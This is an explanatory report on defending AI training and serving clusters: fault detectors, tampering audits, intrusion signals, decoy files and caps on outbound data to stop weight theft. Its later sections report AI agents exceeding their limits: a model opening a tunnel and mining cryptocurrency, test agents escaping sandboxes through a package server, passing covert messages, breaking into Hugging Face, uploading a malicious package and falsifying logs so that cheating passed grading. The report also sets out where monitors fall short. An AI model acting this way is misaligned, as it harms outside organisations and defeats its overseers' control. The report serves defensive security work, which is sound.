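*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Wang cites another cluster, with roughly 10,000 GPUs, that had 100–230 critical failures a week. In a separate five-month record, unusually slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs.

Network trouble accounts for a modest but important share of training failures. Lin and colleagues cite 15.8% at Alibaba and 8.3% in one type of cluster at Microsoft's Azure. The share can be much higher. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library*, found that failed links were the most common type of failure in one cluster over ten months of 2025. Many of these link failures were brief, and about half of the brief ones cleared within seconds.

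These faults are hard to trace because the workers wait for one another. If one worker stops before a collective operation, every other worker in the group stalls, and a healthy one may be the first to report a timeout. An investigator who examines only the machine that raised the alarm could easily miss the faulty one.

### What the fault detectors caught

Most of the evidence on monitoring training jobs comes from systems that look for these faults. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes one that ByteDance had used for more than a year. Every second, the system collects measurements such as processor use, GPU activity and signs of network congestion from each machine. For each type of measurement, a small neural network removes noise. The system then calculates how far each machine's readings differ from those of all the others. If the same machine remains the outlier for about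 four minutes, the system raises an alert.

The researchers trained Minder on the first three months of data, then tested it on real faults from a set of 150. It had a precision of 0.904, meaning about 90% of its alerts named the right machine, and a recall of 0.883, meaning it found about 88% of the faults. A simpler statistical method had a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.767. Minder processes the data in 3.6 seconds, but it runs only at intervals, for example every eight minutes, and waits for abnormal behaviour to persist before it sends an alert. An alert can therefore come several minutes after the fault.

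The study also shows why a defender needs several kinds of measurement. Memory errors affected processor use in 80% of cases. Slowdowns in the connection between a machine's components never affected processor use but always appeared in the congestion readings.

Zhang and colleagues' system, VCCL, is a modified version of NVIDIA's communication library that has run on clusters of up to 24,000 GPUs. It times groups of RDMA messages and reports a network problem only when two things happen together:

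- bandwidth falls by more than 50% from its recent average for the same kind of operation
- the data waiting to leave the network card exceeds twice its previous maximum

The second condition prevents many false alarms. When the researchers stopped a job, bandwidth fell but no data was waiting, so VCCL correctly raised no alarm. It also raised none during normal operation or when another program slowed the GPUs. When the researchers added competing network traffic, bandwidth fell and data piled up, and VCCL reported a problem. These four tests don't provide a false-positive rate.

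In *eACGM*, Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) compared different layers of the system. Their software attaches probes to the operating system, learns which combinations of readings are common, and flags improbable ones. They trained GPT-2 on two machines with six GPUs each and deliberately caused delays, overloads and network faults.

| Layer monitored | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Communication library (NCCL) | 85.04% |
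| PyTorch, the training framework | 76.45% |
| Python | 76.25% |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software | 73.84% |
| GPU hardware readings | 65.12% |

The communication library gave the best results, but the scores are less impressive than they look because the data contained about five normal samples for every abnormal one. If each layer had that mix, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 83% of the time, and only the communication library scored higher.

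The tests of Minder, VCCL and eACGM used faults, with no adversary trying to avoid detection. The three systems mainly detect work that has slowed down, stopped or become erratic, but a careful thief leaves the job running normally. The hour-long theft above would reduce a link's bandwidth by far less than half. A thief using a full 400-gigabit link could send the same weights in about three seconds. That might trigger VCCL's rule, but it would end long before Minder's four minutes were up.

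Even an attack that triggers an alarm could be mistaken for a fault. Deng and colleagues found an average of two faults a day. At that rate, and with Minder's measured accuracy, a 54-day job would produce about 105 alerts, of which about ten would be false. Engineers are used to clearing these alerts by replacing the machine, and they might treat an alert caused by an intruder the same way.

### Tampering with the run itself

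A saboteur can change gradients, data or checkpoints without changing the usual size, timing or destination of the messages, so the defender has to check the values inside the messages or the resulting model. Each of the usual checks misses something different.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, the model's prediction error | A large disruption | Small changes, or a hidden trigger |
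| Size of the gradient or update | A sudden jump | Gradual changes and some skipped updates |
| Hashes of the weights in each copy | One copy that differs | A change that reaches every copy |
| Hash of a saved checkpoint | An edit after saving | Errors already in the weights |
| Recomputing a step | Computation that went wrong | Poisoned data that the recomputation also uses |

A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes.

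Hardware faults can set off all of these checks. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites an analysis by Meta that found silent data corruption (hardware errors that raise no alarm) in about one in 1,000 machines. The paper also gives an expected rate of one event every week or two in large training runs. Once an all-reduce adds a wrong gradient to the total, every worker receives the result and the source is no longer visible, whether the error came from a fault or from deliberate tampering.

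Poolside compares hashes of the weights across copies of the model, which should stay identical to the last bit. During one run, the company found a machine making silent arithmetic errors. The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient, had peaked at around one million. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs. The hashes also exposed ordinary software bugs, including one in which the checkpoint code left one group of workers with more precise optimizer settings than the others. A mismatch therefore proves that copies have diverged, but it doesn't show why.

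Matching hashes don't rule out tampering. If someone alters a gradient before the all-reduce, every copy applies the same wrong update, so the hashes still match.

Recomputing a suspicious step helps narrow down the cause. With the same data, weights and random choices, and software set to give repeatable results, a healthy machine should get the same answer again. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google, while training its Gemini 2.5 models, repeated about 0.25% of steps because of suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each device to locate the error. Only 6% of the repeats, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps, turned out to involve real hardware corruption.

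Choosing which steps to repeat is the hard part. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes recomputing a step when the size of the weight update jumps or the gradient norm is no longer finite. In one example, a brief injected fault made the update jump sharply. The loss then rose briefly and settled slightly higher than before. A saboteur could try to keep each change too small to trigger a repeat.

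Small changes are harder to detect. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector on two small language models and recorded one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. The detector caught 71% of the injected errors in one model and 63% in the other, but only 43% and 41% when an error affected just ten values. The test used artificial hardware errors that were not designed to evade the detector, so a deliberate attacker might evade it more often.

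*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that adding checksums to the matrix arithmetic, which takes less compute than repeating the calculations, didn't detect errors reliably. It suggests running an extra "shadow" copy that repeats one worker's calculations at each step and compares the gradients. This could also help against sabotage if the choice of worker were random and secret, since an intruder couldn't tell when a compromised worker was being checked.

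Wang's SCOUT repeats much less computation. Between training steps, it has equivalent workers run one layer on the same input and compares short signatures of the results. Wang estimates that this adds about 0.3% to training time in a typical setup. On a small test cluster, SCOUT located the faulty worker in all 344 cases of one kind of injected error and raised no alarm in 30 clean runs. But it relies on a majority vote among workers that report honestly, and Wang states that it doesn't protect against arbitrary behaviour. For example, malicious code could compute the test layer correctly and then alter the real gradient.

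Checkpoints need both a hash and numerical tests. A hash recorded when the cluster saves the file can reveal later edits, as long as someone who can change the file can't also change the hash, but it can't show that the weights were correct when saved. SCOUT therefore treats a checkpoint as trustworthy only after the numerical tests pass. For mixture-of-experts models, whose computations vary more, it waits for two complete rounds of tests, because a fault could corrupt the weights just after its own test had passed. The same caution applies to sabotage. If the company keeps only the latest checkpoints, it may have no clean one left when it discovers the problem.

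### A test with a dishonest trainer

Some evidence does come from deliberate tampering. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) considered a customer who pays an outside company to fine-tune a model (adapt it with further training). The company controls every machine and may skip work, change the settings or falsify its records. An intruder who had taken over a training cluster would have similar powers.

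In their design, the company has to hash a record of every step and seal the full set before it learns which steps the auditor will check. It can still lie in the records, but it can't revise them afterward. The auditor then gives each step a suspicion score:

score = |d − median(d)| / b(d) + |u − median(u)| / b(u)

Here d is the change in loss since the previous step, u is the size of the weight update, and b is a measure of how much each normally varies. The auditor picks most of the steps it checks from the 15% with the highest scores and picks the rest at random. To check a step, it loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to that step.

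Xia and colleagues tested the scores, which are based on loss and update size, on a model with seven billion weights. They altered five steps in each of several 200-step runs. When they multiplied the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by four, the top-scoring 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 altered ones. When they skipped updates instead, the top 15% included 1 of the 15, fewer than the two or so expected by chance.

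Random checks don't depend on the attacker leaving a visible mark, but they take more work. If an auditor checks s of N steps and k of them are altered, the chance of picking at least one altered step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Ten random checks among 200 steps have a 23% chance of hitting one of five altered steps. Reaching 90% takes 74 checks. The scores cut this to 19 for the changed learning rate, but raised it to 92 in two of the three runs with skipped updates. Repeating the steps between a checkpoint and the chosen step helps, because the auditor checks those too. With a checkpoint every five steps, ten random checks covered an altered step 55% of the time.

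The researchers also ran a complete audit on a run with two false reports and one skipped update. The auditor rejected the run after finding a step with a reported update size of zero, when recomputing it gave about 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two steps caught those too.

An auditor could choose checks this way for a larger run, but the overhead would be considerable. The method needs matching hardware and software settings that give identical results every time, which lengthened training by 13–50% on the seven-billion-weight model. All the tests used short fine-tuning runs, far smaller than the training of a frontier model. The method also can't detect poisoned data, because an auditor who repeats a step with the same poisoned data gets the same result.

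Detecting poisoned data requires records of where it came from. Poolside can trace text in its training data back through each stage of filtering to the source document. With these records and hashes from each stage, an investigator could look for text that entered without an approved source. The records wouldn't help if an approved source was malicious.

### Deciding whether an anomaly is a fault, a change or an attack

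The order of work below follows from these differences. It is inferred from the fault studies and one simulated attack, and none of the studies described here tested it against real intruders.

1. **Save the evidence.** Automatic recovery may replace a suspect machine within minutes. Deng and colleagues found that this made it hard to confirm afterward whether a removed machine had really been faulty. Copy the logs, flow records and current checkpoint first, and set the machine aside without erasing it.

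2. **Look for a planned change.** Compare the time of the anomaly with job restarts, new settings, maintenance and network failovers. The change should explain the machines involved and the amount of data as well as the timing. An intruder with access to the scheduler could create a plausible entry, so ask the person named in it. Some changes have effects that nobody planned. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a slowdown that engineers traced to a diagnostic test, which had accidentally removed a setting that fixed the GPUs' speed.

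3. **See how far it extends.** A problem on one machine suggests a local fault or a compromised machine. If several groups slow down and share one machine, look there first. If equivalent workers all change together, check the shared code, data and network.

4. **Recompute the step if the results look wrong.** Use a different machine and a checkpoint from before the anomaly. If the answer changes, something went wrong in the original computation, through bad hardware, faulty software or tampering on that machine. If the answer stays the same, look at the data, code and settings, which the second machine also used. It may also be a harmless jump in the loss.

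5. **Test the suspect machine with clean software.** An error that returns after a full reinstallation points to hardware, though an intruder who has altered the machine's low-level software could survive it. An error that disappears settles less, because some chips fail only with particular data or under heavy load. Repeat the original work before clearing the machine.

6. **Search for actions that a fault wouldn't cause.** A failing chip can slow a job or corrupt a number, but it doesn't log in with an administrator's account, read an old checkpoint or send data to a new outside address. Any of these without an authorised explanation should move the case to the security team, even if the machine also has a genuine hardware fault.

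If the cause of an anomaly is still unknown, investigators should record it as unknown. Calling it a hardware fault because most anomalies are hardware faults would hide a pattern if the same account, file or destination appeared in the next anomaly.

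## Detecting unauthorized activity on training and serving machines

When a training or serving machine contacts an unknown address or reads another team's model, an intruder may be using the machine, or an engineer may have changed the job without telling the security team. To tell these cases apart, the defender needs a record of what each machine should run and which addresses it should contact.

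For most machines, the record of approved activity is short. A training machine runs one job, starts the same few programs and exchanges data with other training machines, the storage servers and the scheduler. An inference server mainly responds to requests from the gateway. The hard cases are machines that process files from outside and machines that run commands for AI agents (models that act through tools). Their approved work includes running code that nobody has seen before.

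### Signals and their innocent causes

| Signal | Possible attack | Innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New outbound connection | Stolen files leaving, or a program fetching instructions | A software update or a new logging service | The destination, and the program that opened the connection |
| Unusual name lookup | Malicious software looking for its server | A misspelled name in a settings file | Whether the name exists, and how new it is |
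| Probing of internal addresses | A search for other machines to enter | An approved security scan, or a restarted job looking for its workers | The source, and the job's list of peers |
| Unexpected program | A service starting a command shell or a downloader | An engineer debugging, or an installation script | What started the program, and who had logged in |
| Accelerator load without a scheduled job | Cryptocurrency mining | A process left over from a crashed job, or a hardware test | The owner and start time of the process |
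| Model files read by an unusual account | Theft of weights | A backup, a migration or a new deployment | Whether that account's job needed those files |
| Searches for passwords and keys | Preparation to enter other systems | A program loading its own settings | Whether someone then uses the key from a new place |

An alarm on any one of these will mostly be false. In the Los Alamos trial, almost every anomaly came from misconfigured software.

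Elastic, a company that sells security software, suggests concentrating on outcomes. After a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it compared the published accounts with its own detection rules and picked out four events worth an alarm almost anywhere:

- a data-processing program starts a command shell, a downloader or a decoder
- a program collects passwords or keys
- someone uses those keys in an unusual way
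- a recently created program, or one connected with an AI agent, contacts an unusual destination

Everything else can depend on the machine's role. Repeated package installations are normal on a machine that builds software, so a defender can ignore them there. But Elastic advises against trusting everything that an approved agent or data-processing program starts, because an intruder who takes over that program would be trusted too. Elastic matched its rules to published descriptions, so the exercise doesn't measure how many steps the rules would have caught at the time.

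Reads of model files need particular care because the account making them may be authorized to do so. In Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak*, researchers deployed a poisoned model in their own test project on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for training and running models. The model gave them a command line under the account that the service used to run deployed models. That account's read-only access was enough to copy every other deployed model in the project, including the extra weights from fine-tuning. Google has since fixed the flaws.

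An alarm on refused requests would have missed those copies because the service allowed them. The anomaly was one deployment reading other deployments' files. A defender can look for this by listing the files each deployment needs and flagging any other read, as long as someone updates the list when a team moves its models.

### Attacks on exposed AI software

Ray, a free framework that spreads AI work across many machines, runs whatever job it receives. Its makers expect operators to keep it on a closed network, so the job-submission address did not require a login. Many operators left that address open to the internet.

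The first known wave of attacks, called ShadowRay, ran from September 2023 to March 2024, according to OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet*. The security company Oligo disclosed it that March, when a few thousand Ray servers were exposed. Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a second campaign by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. When that report came out in November 2025, more than 200,000 Ray servers were reachable, although some were traps set by researchers and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

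The attackers first submitted a tiny job that made the server contact a unique domain name. If the request arrived, they knew that the server would run their commands. They then used Ray's scheduler to start mining software on every machine in the cluster. Because the miner ran as a scheduled job, the fifth signal in the table, accelerator load without a scheduled job, might not have caught it. Defenders also have to check that a known account submitted the job and that someone approved it.

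The intruders also disguised the work:

- They set their software to use about 60% of a cluster's processors, which leaves the owner's jobs running.
- They renamed the miner to look like part of the operating system.
- They sent mining traffic over an encrypted connection on the port that ordinary web traffic uses.
- On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied.

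In that last case, as with the imitation miner described earlier, a second reading gave the miner away.

Other traces were harder to hide. Infected machines downloaded a script from the same outside site every 15 minutes. The attackers kept remote command lines open, one for 22 hours. Ray's job history recorded the commands they submitted and the error messages they used to correct their mistakes.

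Oligo sells software for detecting such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but any operator could have read these records. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that outside researchers found the campaign, and they mention no alarm raised by a victim. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another server, the intruders could reach a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets.

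Blocking the attackers' known addresses had little lasting effect. GitLab, a code-sharing site, removed their account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November they had moved to its competitor GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they opened a new account within two hours. Alarms triggered by behaviour, such as the regular downloads, would have kept working after both moves. An operator could also have found the underlying mistake before any attack by testing whether the job-submission address accepted connections from outside.

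A smaller case in July 2026 shows how little time an operator may have. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over an application that ran on the cloud service Modal and did not require a login. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents shared instructions for attacking it at 03:32 UTC on 9 July, and the first agent ran commands there about five hours later, at 08:30. They then used the application as a relay to reach other systems.

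### What one published rule matches

Security companies publish detection rules that operators can load into their monitoring software. Splunk's *Ollama Possible Model Exfiltration Data Leakage* covers Ollama, a free program that runs language models on a user's own machines. According to Splunk's description, the rule looks for clients that repeatedly request information about the server's models. These requests can reveal a model's architecture, settings and system prompt, but not its weights.

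The search itself does something else:

1. It reads the response time, source address and requested path from each line of the server's log.
2. It discards every request that took 55 seconds or less.
3. It groups the remaining requests by source and path in 15-minute periods.
4. It rates each group as high severity if the average time is above 50 seconds, medium if it is above 40, and low otherwise.

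The rule's second step keeps only requests that take more than 55 seconds. A request for a model's settings usually takes far less, so the rule would discard the requests it describes. The rule also doesn't check which path the user requested or require more than one request, so a single long answer from a slow machine would match. Since only requests above 55 seconds reach the last step, every match is rated "high".

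Splunk labels the rule experimental and leaves it off by default, and the rule's page shows its automated tests as failing. The page also lists known false positives: dashboards that poll the server, health checks, automatic deployment tests, staff taking inventory, and users browsing the available models.

Those false positives would remain even if the search counted the right requests. A dashboard that requests the list of models every 30 seconds makes 30 requests in 15 minutes. An intruder who requests the list once and then the details of ten models makes 11. A limit between the two would flag the dashboard and miss the intruder. Recording which addresses normally make these requests and flagging new ones would probably work better. Security teams should test any borrowed rule on a known attack and a day of normal traffic before relying on it.

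### Decoy model files

A canary is a decoy that no authorized user has a reason to touch, so a defender can treat any access to it as suspicious without a baseline of normal activity. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to make one from a model file. The method depends on pickle, a Python file format that can run code when someone loads the file.

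1. The defender registers a unique internet name with an alert service and notes where the decoy will be.
2. A script adds a short piece of code to a copy of a model file. The model still works, but loading it also looks up the unique name.
3. The defender gives the file an attractive name and puts it in a private store where staff have no reason to go.
4. An intruder copies the file and later loads it.
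5. The lookup reaches the alert service, which notifies the defender. Since each decoy has its own name, the defender knows which store the intruder entered.

The decoy model file contains code that sends an alert over the internet when someone loads the file. Copying the file does not trigger the alert, so a thief could copy the whole store and load the decoy months later, or never. The alert also fails if the thief loads the file on a machine without internet access, or inspects it first and removes the code. An intruder who knows which model to take can ignore the decoy.

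NVIDIA expects few false alarms when the defender places the file well, but it doesn't give a measured rate. A curious employee could trigger one, as could a malware scanner that opens every file in a sandbox.

The format is another drawback. NVIDIA itself prefers the safetensors format, because loading an untrusted pickle file can run an attacker's code. A pickle decoy would stand out at a company that has banned the format. Such a company can instead use an ordinary safetensors file as the decoy and set an alarm on any read of it in the storage log. The alarm goes off when someone copies the file, regardless of what they do with it next, though it needs a list of exceptions for backup software. The two methods cover different failures, since the storage alarm depends on the company's own logs, while the pickle decoy can still send an alert after the file has left the company's systems.

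### An alarm traced to the model

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a security incident involving the team that trained ROME, a model built to carry out programming tasks. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed internal addresses, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The training measurements had shown no sign of a problem.

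The engineers first assumed the cause was a misconfigured firewall or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with system measurements and records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular attempts in which the model was using tools and running code. The logs of those attempts showed the model issuing the commands that led to the connections.

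In one case, the model had opened a tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could let someone bypass the firewall's limits on incoming traffic. It had also used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. No task required either action, and the team attributes both to side effects of the training.

Matching times would have been weak evidence without the commands. If 1,000 copies of a model each call a tool every 20 seconds, 50 tool calls start every second, and any alert will coincide with some of them. The defender has to find the call that came from the flagged machine and check whether its command could have produced the connection that triggered the alert.

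Even then, the log shows which program acted but may not show why. An outsider can hide instructions in a file that the model reads, and the log would still show the model making the connection. An investigator therefore has to read the model's input before the command as well as the command itself. *Let It Flow* doesn't give the number of alerts or how long the search took, so the case supports the method but doesn't show how fast it is.

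### Three months of warnings at OpenAI

The ROME engineers suspected an outsider but found that their own model was responsible. OpenAI staff traced an alarm to a model early on but underestimated it.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. They found ways to use that server to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's report gives the following sequence.

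| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff or sensors noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | A team saw an agent using the messages, and forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | An alert on a sweep of network ports | Staff traced it to the test and let the run continue |
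| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | An alert after the server failed | Staff rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported | None |
| 19 July | Gained control of machines in OpenAI's research cluster | An alert on unusual identity-related requests | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

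The agents left their first known file on the server on 20 April, three months before the last alert. That alert came 11 days after they regained internet access on 8 July and eight days after their first command on Hugging Face's machines. Separate activity inside OpenAI triggered it, and none of the alerts in the report came from the break-in itself.

The alert of 27 June came closest to preventing it. The responders worked out which test was responsible and that the agents were using the package server both for messages and as a way into the network, but they advised that the run didn't need to stop. An agent that runs hacking exercises is supposed to scan machines, which offered an innocent explanation for the port sweep but not for the use of the package server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the messages at the time.

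Unlike most machines, the sandboxes should have made no connections to the internet, so a single one would have been enough for an alarm. That test missed requests sent through the package server, which was allowed to connect to the internet, because they left the network as the server's traffic. On 9 July, OpenAI's controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the server. A blocked attempt from a machine with no reason to connect is worth a separate alert.

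Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. Its monitoring uses a language model to sort through security records, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the detection to a combination of signals. The agents had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Afterward, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the alert took longer in this case.

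To reconstruct the attack, the company had other models read a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack commands, so it ran an open model on its own machines.

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not whose. Elastic lists some signs that point to an agent rather than a person:

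- repeating an action that has already succeeded
- following a skilled step with a malformed command
- searching for the names of AI tests

An investigator can use these as a reason to look for an automated source, but not to identify who owns it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the companies identified OpenAI's models as the source five days later. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, not knowing that its own models were involved. The two companies linked their investigations when OpenAI found stolen passwords and keys in its agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server.

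OpenAI has since added sensors on the machines and tripwires similar to canaries, and has expanded its use of models that read an agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI says the current version of this model-based monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That was a test on a known case by people who knew what to look for, and it doesn't measure the number of false alarms or the chance of catching a different kind of break-in.

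### What Anthropic found in old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and within a day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In six of the runs, about one in 23,500, a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation.

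The models could reach the internet without escaping their test environments because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the environments' supplier had left the connection open. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. A simple alarm on any outgoing connection might have caught it during the first run.

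Anthropic reached two of the three organisations under attack, and neither had detected the activity. In the most serious incident, a model had entered a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Automatic checks at PyPI, a public library of Python software, were the only defence that reacted. They removed a malicious package that a model had uploaded, but it had been available for about an hour and 15 systems had run it.

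A much larger search followed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a first pass flagged 9.2 million of the transcripts, or about 2%, for closer review. Reading those at one minute each would take a person more than 17 years without a break, so Anthropic used its own models for much of the work. In August, the search turned up one more incident, which dated from January.

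Continuous monitoring can miss such cases too if it reads only a sample. The security blog ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the rates for Anthropic's internal traffic. One monitor reads a quarter of the important tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. The blog adds that the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in that second group. If a monitor reads a share p of transcripts at random, and an incident leaves signs in n of them, the chance of reading at least one is

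P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a sampling rate of 0.2%, even a monitor that recognises every sign has only about a 1.2% chance of detecting an incident that shows up in six transcripts. The incident would have to appear in about 1,150 transcripts for that chance to reach 90%. Sampling can therefore show how common a frequent problem is, but it is unlikely to catch a rare one.

Since these incidents, Anthropic has built a classifier that checks an agent's actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This would shorten the delay from months to moments in the cases it recognises. Its usefulness will depend on its error rates, which Anthropic's description doesn't include.

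### Linking each connection to its cause

These cases took so long partly because the evidence was in separate places. The firewall records the machine and the destination, the scheduler records which job was running on that machine, and the agent's transcript contains the command. An investigator needs to be able to match these records without guessing.

When a firewall flags a connection, investigators should be able to use the logs to trace it to the program that opened it, the job that program was part of, and the account that submitted the job. If an agent was running, they should also be able to find the exact tool call and the transcript around it. They can then tell within minutes whether the connection came from an update, an engineer, an intruder or a model. A connection that can't be traced to a job should raise an alarm for that reason alone.

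Shared accounts prevent investigators from tracing a request to the task that made it. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same password for the package server, so a record of that password's use couldn't identify the agent. Each task needs its own credential, and any shared server that fetches things from the internet has to log which task made each request, because the firewall's record identifies only the server.

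The best place to link a command to its network connection is a checkpoint that handles both. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that sends network requests through a proxy, a program between the agent and the internet. The proxy identifies each request's destination and checks it against a policy that depends on what the shell has already read. An agent that had opened a confidential file could then lose permission to contact a public site that another agent could still reach. The proxy refuses forbidden requests but lets the rest of the command continue.

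*Flowsh* treats even a request to read a web page as a way to send data, since the address can carry a message. It cites OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki. The log therefore has to include the full address of each request as well as the name of the site. Full addresses can contain passwords and private data, so the log needs protection.

Comparing an agent's transcript with its traffic also requires knowing what that traffic normally looks like. *ANT* (2026) is a dataset for this kind of audit, with network traffic from five combinations of coding agent and model. Three combinations use Claude Code with different models, so a researcher can separate the effect of the model from that of the agent software.

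The agent must not be able to edit the record of its commands. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the OpenAI case with the research group Redwood Research. Their report covers about 1,200 agents over seven days. Some of the agents tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scorer would accept their cheating, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified material. OpenAI says it saw attempts to alter records of tool use, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if the agents falsified what they wrote themselves but couldn't reach the separate record of their commands. Either way, the program that runs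 the tools should write that record and send it to a machine that the agent can't reach.

If an agent's activity isn't recorded, investigators may never be able to confirm why it did something harmful. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee's agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster. The company was monitoring neither the employee's AI use nor the extra agents, so staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no transcript to confirm this.

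The company also has to keep records long enough to investigate incidents discovered months later. Intruders may have been using Ray clusters for 14 months before Oligo described the second campaign, and Anthropic found its January incident in August. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it would have had none from January to search.

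## Capping and watching the data that leaves

OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to notice what their agents had done. A thief with full use of a 400-gigabit link could copy one terabyte of weights in about 20 seconds. No investigation is that fast, so a defender has to slow the transfer down to have time to investigate.

Model weights can take up terabytes, so a cap on the data leaving the machines that hold them slows a theft even if no detector recognises it. A cap would not protect a store of passwords in this way, because the store may take up only a few megabytes and any limit loose enough for daily work would let it out in moments.

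### The 2024 proposal

Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) proposes that a company might cap the total data its inference servers send out over a model's life. If the total stayed below the size of the weights, an intruder who controlled every server still couldn't get a full copy out over the network.

Capping outbound data to protect a model's weights requires the model's legitimate output to be no larger than the weights. Greenblatt argued that the two might be of similar size for a company's best model. Under a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. A company that expected its model to generate vastly more text than it was trained on would probably do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expected lifetime output to be at most 10 to 100 times the training text, and perhaps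 much less. Most of the tokens a model handles are prompts, which don't need to leave the servers again.

The proposal illustrates this with a future model whose weights take up 100 terabytes. If the model wrote a 100,000-token book for each of eight billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens, or 1,600 terabytes at two bytes each, 16 times the size of the weights. If the company could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up only 10 terabytes, so the scheme depends heavily on compression.

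Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that the proposal would cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that it would be a useful defence even without that guarantee. No security specialist had reviewed it. The proposal works less well for cheaper models, which companies build to answer huge numbers of requests and which therefore write far more text for their size.

### What later traffic figures imply

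Google's models processed about one quadrillion tokens in July 2025. If a tenth were output, at two bytes each, the models produced about 7 terabytes of text a day, or 700 gigabytes from each of ten data centres sharing the work equally. The one-tenth share and the ten data centres are guesses, and traffic has grown since.

Elon Musk has said that Grok 4, a model from his company xAI, has three trillion weights. Those would take up 1.5 to 3 terabytes, depending on how precisely xAI stores each one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, refers to "multi-terabyte model weights".

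A busy data centre may therefore send out about as much text in a day as its model's weights take up. Greenblatt compared the weights with output over the model's whole life. At one terabyte a day, a one-terabyte model would send out about 180 times its own size in six months. The best model may account for only part of a company's traffic, but a lifetime cap below the size of the weights still looks impractical. A daily cap is more realistic, though it would delay theft rather than prevent it.

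Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte and its servers send out 1 terabyte of text a day. The company can't cap outgoing data below 1 terabyte a day without cutting off customers. A thief who took over the whole connection would need one day to copy the model.

### Compressing the outgoing text

If the same responses took up less space, the company could lower the cap. Redwood Research describes a way to do this with two groups of machines and a weaker model that the company can afford to lose:

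1. The outer machines receive a prompt and pass it to the inner machines, which hold the valuable weights.
2. The strong model writes a response.
3. The weaker model, running beside it, calculates how likely each token of that response was. The inner machines use these probabilities to encode the response.
4. The outer machines have their own copy of the weaker model. They use it to decode the response and send the text to the user.

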